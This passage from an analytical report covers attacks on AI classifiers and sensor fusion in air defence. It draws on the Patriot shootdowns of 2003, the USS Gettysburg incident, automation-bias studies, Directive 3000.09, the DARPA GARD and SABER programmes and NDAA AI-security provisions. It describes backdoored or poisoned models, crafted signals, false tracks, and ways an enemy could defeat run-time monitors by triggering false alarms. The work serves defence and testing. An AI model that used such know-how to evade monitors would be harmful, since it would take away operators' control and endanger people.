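For each command post, testers would compare the fused picture with what the post's own sensors would have shown. A worse fused picture would mean that fusion had spread the error to that post, while a better one would mean that fusion had contained it. Testers should run the same attacks against plain fusion, fusion with a disagreement alarm, fusion with trust scores like MATE's, and a learned model. They should measure position errors, false tracks, identities that moved to the wrong object, and how many seconds each system took to recover.

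The exercise should include many low-flying drones that only one radar can see, and the testers should count how many of them each system rejects. A system that removed every false track but also rejected a tenth of these real drones would be hard to recommend. The defender would then probably gain more from a second radar or a camera covering the same area than from better software.

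## Can operators catch a false picture in time?

If neither the classifier nor the fusion software detects false data, the operator is the last safeguard. Human review is the most common answer to manipulated AI output, but operators have little time for it. In the best-documented failures, the crews also had little evidence that the screen was wrong, and the army had taught them to trust it.

### How many seconds a crew has

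Suppose a radar first sees a missile at distance R, the defence must stop it at distance r, the missile flies at speed v and the interceptor averages speed u. The time left for every decision is

(R − r)/v − r/u

In an illustrative case not based on any particular weapon, a missile flying at 250 m/s appears at 30 km and must be stopped at 10 km, so the defence has 80 seconds. An interceptor averaging 800 m/s takes 12.5 seconds to reach the 10 km point, which leaves 67.5 seconds before it must launch. If ten missiles arrive together and one operator checks them in turn, that time falls to less than seven seconds per missile.

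| Situation | Time for all decisions | Time per target, ten targets |
|---|---|---|
| Missile as described | 67.5 s | 6.8 s |
| Crew waits 15 s for four sensor comparisons | 52.5 s | 5.3 s |
| Crew keeps time for a second shot | 44.5 s | 4.5 s |
| Hills hide the missile until 20 km | 27.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Drone at 500 km/h instead of a missile | 131.5 s | 13.2 s |

The third row assumes the crew needs five seconds to see whether the first interceptor hit. The first shot then has to meet the missile farther out, so the crew must launch it 23 seconds sooner.

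An attacker can also use up the operator's time by adding false tracks. Adding ten false tracks to ten real ones halves the time available for each track to 3.4 seconds. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, one operator can finish only three checks in the total time available, however many tracks are on the screen. A second operator helps only if the two don't have to share a camera or wait for the same commander.

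### What the Patriot crews saw in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer compared the aircraft's flight path with programmed criteria broad enough to cover many such missiles from around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent.

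The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared that meant an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them.

A Patriot screen displays the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. Each icon shows the crew a label but little of the evidence behind it. The crew had about a minute to decide, and FlightGlobal reported that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time.

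They did make one check, sending the coded challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF), but the Tornado did not reply. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery could not try a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the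 system.

The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had long worked on the system, describes what happened in *Patriot Wars*. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before a missile was launched. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes that the interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18 instead. He doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

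According to the published accounts, the causes in these two cases were programmed criteria, interference, faulty equipment, poor communications and training. Neither case was an attack or a machine learning failure, but they show the harm that trust in automation can do. An enemy who inserted a false track would also put a crew in much the same position as the interference did in the F/A-18 case.

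The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operation was "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights. There were two mistaken engagements, about one for every 20,000 flights, but these were 18 per cent of the eleven American Patriot engagements. When friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, a system can identify almost every object correctly and a large share of its alarms can still be false.

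Patriot crews could have known that the system might misclassify tracks. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had already shown this problem, but that the information did not reach operator training.

### A check that nobody knew was broken

The problem persists with more recent equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. Both crews survived. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had misidentified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. The ship's IFF equipment, which should have identified the jets as friendly, was not working, and the sailors on watch did not know this. The data link that shared aircraft positions had also failed repeatedly.

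Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the strike group's watch officer gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, so this delay did not cause the first shot, but it shows that people can be slow to act even after hearing evidence of a mistake.

In both the Tornado and the Gettysburg cases, operators had a check that was supposed to be independent of the computer's label, but it failed without their knowledge. A missing IFF reply can mean an enemy, a broken transponder or a broken receiver. An attacker who disables the check may therefore do as much harm as one who falsifies the label.

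It is too early to add the friendly-fire losses of the 2026 Iran war to this evidence. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences for shooting down three aircraft in March, but Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* says neither government has confirmed which weapon hit them. Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) says the investigation into an F-16 lost on 4 December is still open.

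### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is operators' tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. Hawley concluded in a 2007 report that it was a cause of the Patriot shootdowns, based on inquiry documents, interviews and observation. An experiment, by contrast, can compare people who have an automated aid with people who don't.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students performed a simplified flying task while watching gauges that were always accurate. Some also had an aid that announced problems and recommended actions, and that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce a problem, students with the aid responded to the problem 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges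 contradicted, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases.

These were students at a desk, and an experienced crew might do better. But the students knew that the gauges were always correct, an advantage air defenders rarely have. A radar operator who doubts the computer can often check it only against another imperfect sensor.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, in some cases with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public who faced no real attack, so the study is little guide to how large the effect would be in a missile crew. But the pattern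 suggests that a short introductory course on AI could leave operators trusting it too much.

The two kinds of error in the 1999 experiment correspond to two kinds of attack. An attacker can create a false hostile track, which can lead the crew to follow bad advice, or cause the software to label a drone as a bird, so that the crew gets no warning. The second attack is harder to catch because the operator has to notice the drone without any prompt from the software.

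### Approving each shot or holding a veto

"Human oversight" can mean two arrangements. In the Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if a person authorises the shot, which specialists call having a human "in the loop". In its automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it, which they call having a human "on the loop". If the operator runs out of time, the system lets the target through in semi-automatic mode but shoots at it in automatic mode.

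Suppose the software selects ten tracks to engage, and the operator has time to check six, chosen at random, and judges those six perfectly. If nine of the ten are hostile and one is friendly, a system that fires only with the operator's approval lets through an average of 3.6 hostile objects. A system that fires unless the operator vetoes it lets none through, but fires on an average of 0.4 friendly aircraft. If only one track is hostile and nine are friendly, the approval system lets through an average of 0.4 hostile objects, and the veto system fires on an average of 3.6 friendly aircraft.

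A veto therefore suits a heavy raid with few friendly aircraft about, while approval suits crowded skies. But the enemy can influence which situation the defenders think they are in. For example, false hostile tracks could lead a commander to switch to automatic mode while airliners are still flying.

The F/A-18 case also shows the danger of mixing the two arrangements. Commanders had added a form of approval by keeping the launchers on standby, but an order to ready the launchers removed it. The officer who gave that order either didn't know or didn't remember that the batteries were in automatic mode.

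Operators can also give approval without checking the recommendation. In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, however it is officially classified. An operator who approves every recommendation in two seconds does little except delay the shot. Neither an approval step nor a veto helps with the drone labelled as a bird, because the software never proposes a shot.

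### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on this question is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* (Directive 3000.09), whose current version dates from January 2023. It requires both designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and rigorous checks of hardware and software. The people who use the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

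The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term and says no fixed level of judgment suits every case. The directive also exempts some supervised systems that defend crewed bases or ships against very fast or very large attacks from an extra review by senior officials. A veto can therefore satisfy the policy, and in some circumstances so can a commander's decision before the raid about where and when the automatic mode may operate.

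Some official assurances therefore go further than the directive's text. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Pentagon cites the directive as maintaining that a human operator has always been "in the loop". The Patriot's automatic mode does not have a human in the loop in the usual sense of the phrase.

The wording may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or curtailed operators' judgment. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warned that people routinely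 confuse semi-autonomous weapons with operator-supervised ones.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft Senate defence bill that would put some of the policy into law. The bill would require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". But a commander can have that responsibility and still lack the means to make a good decision. The Navy's investigators held the Gettysburg's captain responsible, but also found that he had little awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it.

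### When crews stop using the system

Too little trust in a system can disable a defence as effectively as too much. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units' operations, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each target. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to get that permission. In effect, the decision took the Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction did no harm, but the commanders could not have known that in advance.

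An enemy could aim to make the crew lose trust in the software. In the earlier example of a raid with 40 decoys, a crafted signal raised the number of wasted interceptors from 4 to 20. If the crew then switches the classifier off and fires at everything, it wastes 40, so the loss of trust adds 20 wasted interceptors, compared with 16 from the deception itself. Switching the classifier off may still be right if the enemy can make armed drones look like decoys, but the crew would need to know how often that happens.

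False alarms can produce the same loss of trust. If a system reports ten real threats and two false ones, 83 per cent of its warnings are correct. If the enemy adds 40 more false tracks, the figure drops to 19 per cent, and a crew has good reason to hesitate. The enemy may not need an attack that works for long, because a few publicised successes, or a believable claim to have stolen the model, could lead commanders to impose restrictions like those of 2003.

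Fear of punishment can also make crews hesitate. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight. Whoever was right, an operator who expects a reprimand for a mistaken shot has a reason to wait, and an enemy gains from the delay.

### Training, confidence displays and independent views

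Training is the cheapest remedy and the one that armies most often choose. The Patriot crews' training had clear faults. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow aircraft had atrophied. The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills". The Defense Science Board recommended confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". To prepare crews for a false picture, these would include false tracks, failed IFF and wrong classifications reported with high confidence.

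Training has had mixed results so far. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army now taught crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications, but had not substantially lengthened their training. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Operators also moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and training can't solve that problem of attention.

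Confidence displays can help operators judge when to doubt the software in cases of ordinary uncertainty, such as a weak echo in heavy rain. They offer much less protection against an attack, because the confidence score usually comes from the same model that the attacker has fooled.

A display showing which checks are working would be more useful. The crew that fired on the Tornado would have seen that one set of IFF codes was missing, and the Gettysburg's crew would have seen that the lack of a friendly reply meant nothing. The officer who reviewed the Tornado inquiry similarly recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a test of the system with a ground or air controller after each take-off.

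An independent sensor view gives the operator new evidence. Suppose 80 per cent of the tracks that the software labels hostile really are, and a camera that works separately is right 90 per cent of the time. If the camera indicates that the object is friendly, the chance that it is hostile drops to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 31%

That is a good reason to hold fire if time allows. Rechecking the fused picture would not change the odds, because it contains the same data that produced the label. The camera's aim and classification must also come from something other than the suspect software, or the camera and the label could be wrong together.

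Independent camera checks take time and depend on the weather. At seven seconds per target, an operator can't inspect every object. It makes sense to reserve the checks for tracks where a mistake would be worst, such as a supposed missile on an airliner's route, and for a random sample of objects that the software has classified as birds. Of the three remedies, only camera checks can expose a well-made deception to an operator who has no other reason for suspicion. Crews still need training to know when to believe the camera.

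### Measuring review under attack

To find out whether the crew's review works, testers need to score the software alone, the crew alone and the two together, both on clean data and under attack. If the crew and software together do no better under attack than the software alone, the review adds delay without protecting against the attack.

Counting the false tracks that a crew rejects is not enough, since a crew could reject them all by refusing to fire at anything. Let H be the share of false tracks that the crew rejects and F the share of real threats that it wrongly rejects. Psychologists combine them in a measure of discrimination,

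d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A crew that rejects 80 per cent of false tracks and 10 per cent of real threats scores 2.12. If a course on deception raises those figures to 90 and 40 per cent, the score falls to 1.53. The crew catches more false tracks than before, but only because it has become more suspicious of everything.

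Testers should score cases in which the software proposes a wrong shot separately from those in which it fails to flag a real threat. They should also record how many seconds pass between the first contradictory evidence and the crew's response, and whether that response comes early enough to change the outcome.

Crews must not know whether or when an attack will come. An exercise with a deception every ten minutes would test people who are already looking for tricks, so some sessions need hours of routine traffic first. Testers should compare many crews, because repeated trials with one crew mostly show how that crew performs. They should also keep scoring each crew for several sessions after the attack, to see how long it continues to reject correct advice.

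## How far testing, procurement rules and fallback modes reduce the risk

Adversarial training, dataset audits, zero trust and trust scores each protect against particular attacks, and a defence ministry can't know which attack an enemy will choose. Testing under attack, security rules for suppliers and fallback modes apply to the whole system, but they are less developed. American law has required a policy on securing military AI only since December 2025. Earlier that year, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, warned that nobody had a well-developed way to test fielded AI systems against an enemy.

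### The National Academies' advice to the Air Force

In the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a committee advising the US Air Force ranked ordinary break-ins as the most likely threat to AI systems. It thought attacks that require unrestricted access to a model were unlikely to be practical against a protected Air Force system, which supports Raff's position. But it acknowledged that an attack developed on a more accessible model may work against the protected one, and that camouflage and deception require no access.

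The committee was dissatisfied with the existing research. Experimenters had relied on benchmark data that could not simulate an attack in real operations, and even on those benchmarks nobody understood how much performance a model loses when it is made more robust. The committee recommended that the Air Force fund research into that trade-off for both known and hypothetical attacks. It wanted the work to include ways to keep a system running while under attack, if necessary through human intervention. It also recommended zero trust for every Air Force AI system, a strategy the Pentagon was then applying only to its enterprise systems.

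It is hard to tell how much of this the Air Force has adopted. Cloud One has a zero trust design, but its leaders were already promoting its security in 2023, so the design is weak evidence that the advice changed anything. Directive 3000.09 requires DOT&E to evaluate whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met testing standards in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action", but that rule dates from January 2023 and did not result from the committee's work.

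The clearest evidence on testing suggests slow progress. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) told potential bidders for a DARPA programme that the Pentagon lacked a test range, adequate tools and proper guidelines for teams that test its AI systems by attacking them. Bastian, an Army officer who manages the programme, had a reason to stress the gap. But Congress apparently also saw a gap, since it ordered new testing standards nine months later.

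The Pentagon's leaders have since put more weight on speed. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, argues that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". It calls for removing "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification. This could mean removing obstacles to testing, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is one of the obstacles. A new board can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is a policy, so testing rules that rest only on it are less secure than those in an act of Congress.

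### DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

DARPA has worked first on defences and then on attacks. It created Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) because existing defences protected models only against specific attacks defined in advance (DARPA, 2019). DARPA's *GARD* lists three aims for the programme: to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, to build defences that work against broad categories of attack, and to evaluate those defences more realistically.

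Most of the products DARPA lists are tools for evaluating defences. Armory, a virtual testbed, runs a defence against known attacks in scenarios that testers can repeat and vary. It uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that covers crafted inputs, poisoning and the theft of models. The APRICOT image collection lets researchers test object detectors against physical patches. Google contributed "test dummies", defences with known faults on which researchers can practise finding weaknesses. DARPA (2021) said such practice was necessary because developers often believed that a defence would stop a range of attacks, then found that a minor variation defeated it. None of these tools is specific to radar, so an air defence developer would have to supply suitable recordings and scenarios.

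DARPA's 24-month SABER programme, launched in March 2025, tests complete systems. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers demonstrated most attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. DARPA concludes in *SABER* that the operational risks "remain largely unknown". The programme is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to combine physical deception, crafted inputs, hacking and electronic warfare.

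Bastian planned two exercises of nine months each. In the first, the red team tries to slow down an uncrewed ground vehicle by corrupting what its sensors perceive. In the second, it tries to make a drone with rotors fail in reconnaissance or strike missions. He scores the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to 1. The red team has to raise R by 20 per cent by the third of four experiments, with a goal of 40 per cent by the fourth.

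An attack's score can rise without the attack doing more harm. If the weights are equal and an attack halves the vehicle's speed, so that P is 0.5, with T at 0.4 and C at 0.3, then R is 2.5. Halving the team's preparation time raises R to 3, which meets the 20 per cent target although the vehicle goes no slower. A state that can prepare for years cares little about T, so a buyer should look at P separately. Bastian's slides also list the drone's mission failure rate as its measure under attack. Taken literally, this would lower R as the attack became more effective, so the formula makes sense only if P compares two success rates.

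SABER suits radar classifiers in that it concentrates on discriminative AI, meaning models that classify or detect things rather than generate text, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). But neither exercise involves air defence, and the programme excludes conventional hacking and jamming unless they affect the AI. It can therefore show how much harm an attack on a model does, but not whether an enemy would achieve more by jamming the radar, the point on which Comiter and Raff disagree. DARPA's public pages on SABER report no results yet.

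### What American law requires

The US defence authorization act for 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the defence secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide AI security policy. The policy must include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems to protect them from corruption and manipulation. The secretary also had to review existing practices and report to the armed services committees by 31 August. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reported that the report was still pending about three weeks before that deadline. Section 1512 does not require the Pentagon to publish the policy or the report, so outsiders may never learn how thorough they are.

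The policy must address several named threats, including model tampering, model theft, malicious code hidden in model files and supply chain attacks. It must also cover prompt injection and jailbreaks, two ways to override a language model's instructions. The list omits crafted sensor inputs, the attack most relevant to a radar classifier. The Pentagon can add them because the list is not exhaustive, but it could address every named threat without testing a classifier against a reflector or a false echo.

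U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for suppliers that covers insider threats, data poisoning, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The framework applies to training data, model parameters and the software used to evaluate models. The section sets no deadline for the framework, only for a progress update after 180 days. Contractors will have to follow it only once the Pentagon changes its procurement rules or takes similar action, and the defence secretary must weigh the benefits of new requirements against any slowdown in AI development. The framework must give priority to the "most highly capable" AI systems, which could favour large general-purpose models over a small classifier on a radar truck, even if more lives depend on the classifier.

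Congress told the Pentagon to build on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which sets levels of security for defence contractors. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the scheme's next phase, which would have required outside certification from 10 November, so contractors will continue to assess themselves (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Existing security standards remain in force, and officials argued that the new phase would drive firms out of the defence industry (SC Media, 2026, *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements*). The Pentagon was still studying contractors' comments in September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Self-assessment may be enough when a supplier of radar recordings is careful, but it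 offers little protection if the supplier is careless or dishonest.

Section 1533 of the U.S. National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. A House Armed Services Committee draft of the 2027 act would authorise regional weapons-testing centres, which might provide the test ranges that Bastian found missing.

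### Guidance that nobody has to follow

Official guidance is more detailed than the law but not binding. Vassilev and colleagues state that their taxonomy of attacks is voluntary. The NSA's guidance on AI data security, written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in Australia and New Zealand, lists ten practices, from tracking the origin of data to erasing old drives securely. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an announcement by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, only "encouraged" defence firms and owners of national security systems to review the guidance. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

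Some of the NSA's advice would be useful in a procurement contract. The agency recommends digital signatures that can withstand quantum computers, which would matter more if the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported also affect older signature methods. It also advises buyers to require suppliers to certify formally that their data and models contain no known compromised data. This would discourage suppliers from reusing material known to be compromised, but an honest supplier could still certify a data set that contained an undiscovered backdoor.

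### Attacks that testers did not foresee

One objection to all testing is that it covers only attacks somebody has thought of. The National Academies' committee largely agreed, finding that defences trained against known attacks do not work against novel ones, and that nobody can test a model against every possible backdoor trigger. Even a long series of test flights measures only the attack the testers flew, and the enemy can look for a different one.

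Mathematical proof would avoid this problem by covering every input within stated limits. Vassilev and colleagues note that engineers already use such methods in avionics and cryptography, but that more research is needed to apply them to large neural networks at an acceptable cost. A radar classifier may be small enough to make this easier. Even so, a proof that small changes to a radar return cannot alter the label would not cover a large change, such as the echo from a reflector.

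Testers can avoid part of the objection by causing the failure directly instead of staging an attack. They could make the classifier label every tenth drone as a bird, then measure whether the rest of the defence detected the error and how many drones got through. The result would not depend on whether a reflector, poisoned data or an intruder caused the error. The committee proposed something similar for run-time monitors, which are programs that check a model's output against set limits while it operates. Testers would use a simulated backdoor attack to make the model fail and check that the monitor detected it.

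This reply is good but incomplete. Testers still have to choose which failures to simulate, and a random error does less harm than one that an enemy times for when no other sensor can detect the drone. The committee recommended monitors for attacks that reduce a model's overall performance, but a backdoor that hides only one type of drone might not reduce it enough to set off an alarm. A commander needs both simulated failures, which show how much harm a successful attack would do, and red-team tests, which give some idea of how likely an attack is to succeed.

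### Operating without the model

If a trained model only classifies objects, a crew that switches it off keeps its radar, conventional tracking, coded radio challenge and weapons. The crew can still identify objects by their speed, height and flight plans. If a trained model also merges the sensor data, the crew may be left with a separate picture from each radar unless conventional fusion software is ready to take over. The crew may be unable to switch off a model inside an interceptor after launch. Switching off a model does not remove false tracks that come from a compromised radar or network.

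A crew could also limit the model's role without switching it off. The labels would stay on the screen, but the crew would still run a conventional check on any object labelled a bird or a decoy. Fewer armed drones would get through unchallenged, though the crew would waste more time and interceptors.

A person can order the switch to a fallback mode, or a monitor can trigger it automatically when the model's output goes outside set limits. A failed check of the model file's hash is a clear reason to switch, but changes in the model's behaviour are harder to interpret. The NSA's guidance suggests that a gradual decline in performance probably means the world has changed since training, while an abrupt one more likely means an attack. This rule is unreliable in air defence because a new type of drone can cause an abrupt change without any tampering, and a patient enemy can corrupt a model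 slowly. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting adversarial inputs is equivalent to classifying them robustly, so a monitor that uses only the classifier's inputs has much the same problem to solve.

Suppose a battery stops 90 of 100 drones with a sound model, 40 with a compromised one and 70 with none. If p is the probability that the model is compromised, keeping it on stops an average of

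90 − 50p

drones. Switching it off is better only when p is above 40 per cent. Suppose an enemy compromises the model in 2 per cent of raids, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of these cases but also gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other raids. After an alarm, the chance that the model is compromised is only 27 per cent, so the crew should leave it on. A second alarm from an independent monitor with the same error rates would raise the chance to 87 per cent, and the crew should then switch it off.

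If the crew switches the model off at every alarm, an enemy who can trigger alarms can weaken the defence without fooling the model. In this example, forcing the crew to switch it off lets 30 drones through instead of 10. A successful attack on the model would let 60 through, but sending the battery strange signals may be much easier. The enemy would probably do this just before a mass raid, when operators have the least time to identify targets themselves.

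A better fallback is the most direct protection. If the battery could stop 85 drones without the model, an attacker who forced the switch would get only five more through. Crews need to practise working without the model, because skills decline without use, as the Patriot crews' ability to follow aircraft did before 2003. They also need a rule for switching the model back on, or one false alarm could keep it off all night.

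### Different models and quick replacement

Using different models at different sites can limit how far an attack spreads. Suppose an enemy has found an attack that works on the model at one of ten sites. If all ten share that model, the attack works everywhere. If each has a different model, and the attack carries over to any other model with probability t, it works at an average of

1 + 9t

sites. At the 67 per cent that Xing and colleagues measured in simulation, the enemy could still fool about seven of the ten sites. If the attack carried over only 20 per cent of the time, it would work at about three. The defender therefore has to measure how often the models fail together, because ten models from different manufacturers may still share the same weakness.

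Training each model on a different part of the data would make the models less alike, but in RAND's experiment dividing the data also made each one weaker. Giving each model a different form of input, such as the cadence-velocity diagrams that Czerkawski's team tested, might reduce accuracy less. But if all the models learn from the same poisoned data, they may all acquire the same backdoor.

A single site can also use several models. The NSA's guidance recommends combining distinct models so that poisoned data affecting a few of them doesn't decide the result. If an attack independently fools each of three models 30 per cent of the time, it fools the majority 22 per cent of the time. But if it fools each model 60 per cent of the time, it fools the majority 65 per cent of the time, so a majority vote is slightly worse than using one model.

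The National Academies' committee suggested that the Air Force consider "battle reserve" models, presumably held back so that an enemy could not study them in advance. A reserve would also speed up recovery. Suppose an enemy sends 100 drones a day at the battery in the earlier example. The table shows how many more drones would get through than with a sound model before a replacement is working.

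| Time to detect the problem | Time to replace the model | Mode in the meantime | Additional drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 30 days | Compromised model | 1,750 |
| 5 days | 30 days | Fallback | 850 |
| 2 days | 30 days | Fallback | 700 |
| 5 days | 10 days | Fallback | 450 |
| 5 days | 1 day, from reserve | Fallback | 270 |

In this example, a tested reserve model does more good than faster detection. This assumes that the reserve does not have the same flaw as the main model, which is doubtful if engineers trained both models on the same data. The battery should also store the reserve locally, because a breach can close the update channel, as reportedly happened at Cloud One.

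The Department of War's memorandum could help because it requires programme managers to buy AI in modules that other firms can connect to without the original contractor's help. It also sets a target of putting the latest commercial models into service within 30 days of their public release. That target concerns general-purpose AI rather than radar classifiers, but similar pressure on air defence could lead a force to replace a compromised model with one that nobody had tested properly.

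### Evidence and costs compared

The figures in the table come from different experiments, so they do not rank the protections.

| Protection | Attack it addresses | Evidence that it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Crafted signals | Raised accuracy under attack from 0 to 20–40% on radar recordings | 5–7 points of accuracy on clean recordings |
| Signed data and audits | Poisoned training data | Checking 300 examples has a 95% chance of finding 1% poison, if the auditor can recognise it | Skilled labour and independent records |
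| Zero trust and segmentation | Break-ins | No public measurement in air defence | Extra checks that could lock out a crew |
| Trust scores | False objects from one or two sources | Removed 76–94% of the added error in simulated traffic | Sensors with overlapping coverage |
| Red-team testing | Attacks that testers can devise | No published SABER results | Months of exercises |
| Run-time monitors | Attacks that visibly change the output | Feasibility still under research, according to the National Academies | False alarms |
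| Fallback mode | Attacks on the model | No public test under attack | Weaker defence and extra crew training |
| Different models | Attacks that exploit one model's weakness | 67% carry-over in simulation suggests a modest benefit | Separate training and testing for each model |
| Quick replacement | Any compromised model, once detected | No public figures for air defence | Spare models and the risk of hurried testing |

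Adversarial training and trust scores have the best measured results, but each works against a narrow set of attacks. Fallback modes and quick replacement could limit the harm from an unforeseen attack, but there appear to be no public measurements of either. An air force could start measuring both in its next exercise. It could order a battery, without warning, to switch off its classifier during a simulated raid, then count the drones that get through and time how long the crew takes to install a spare.
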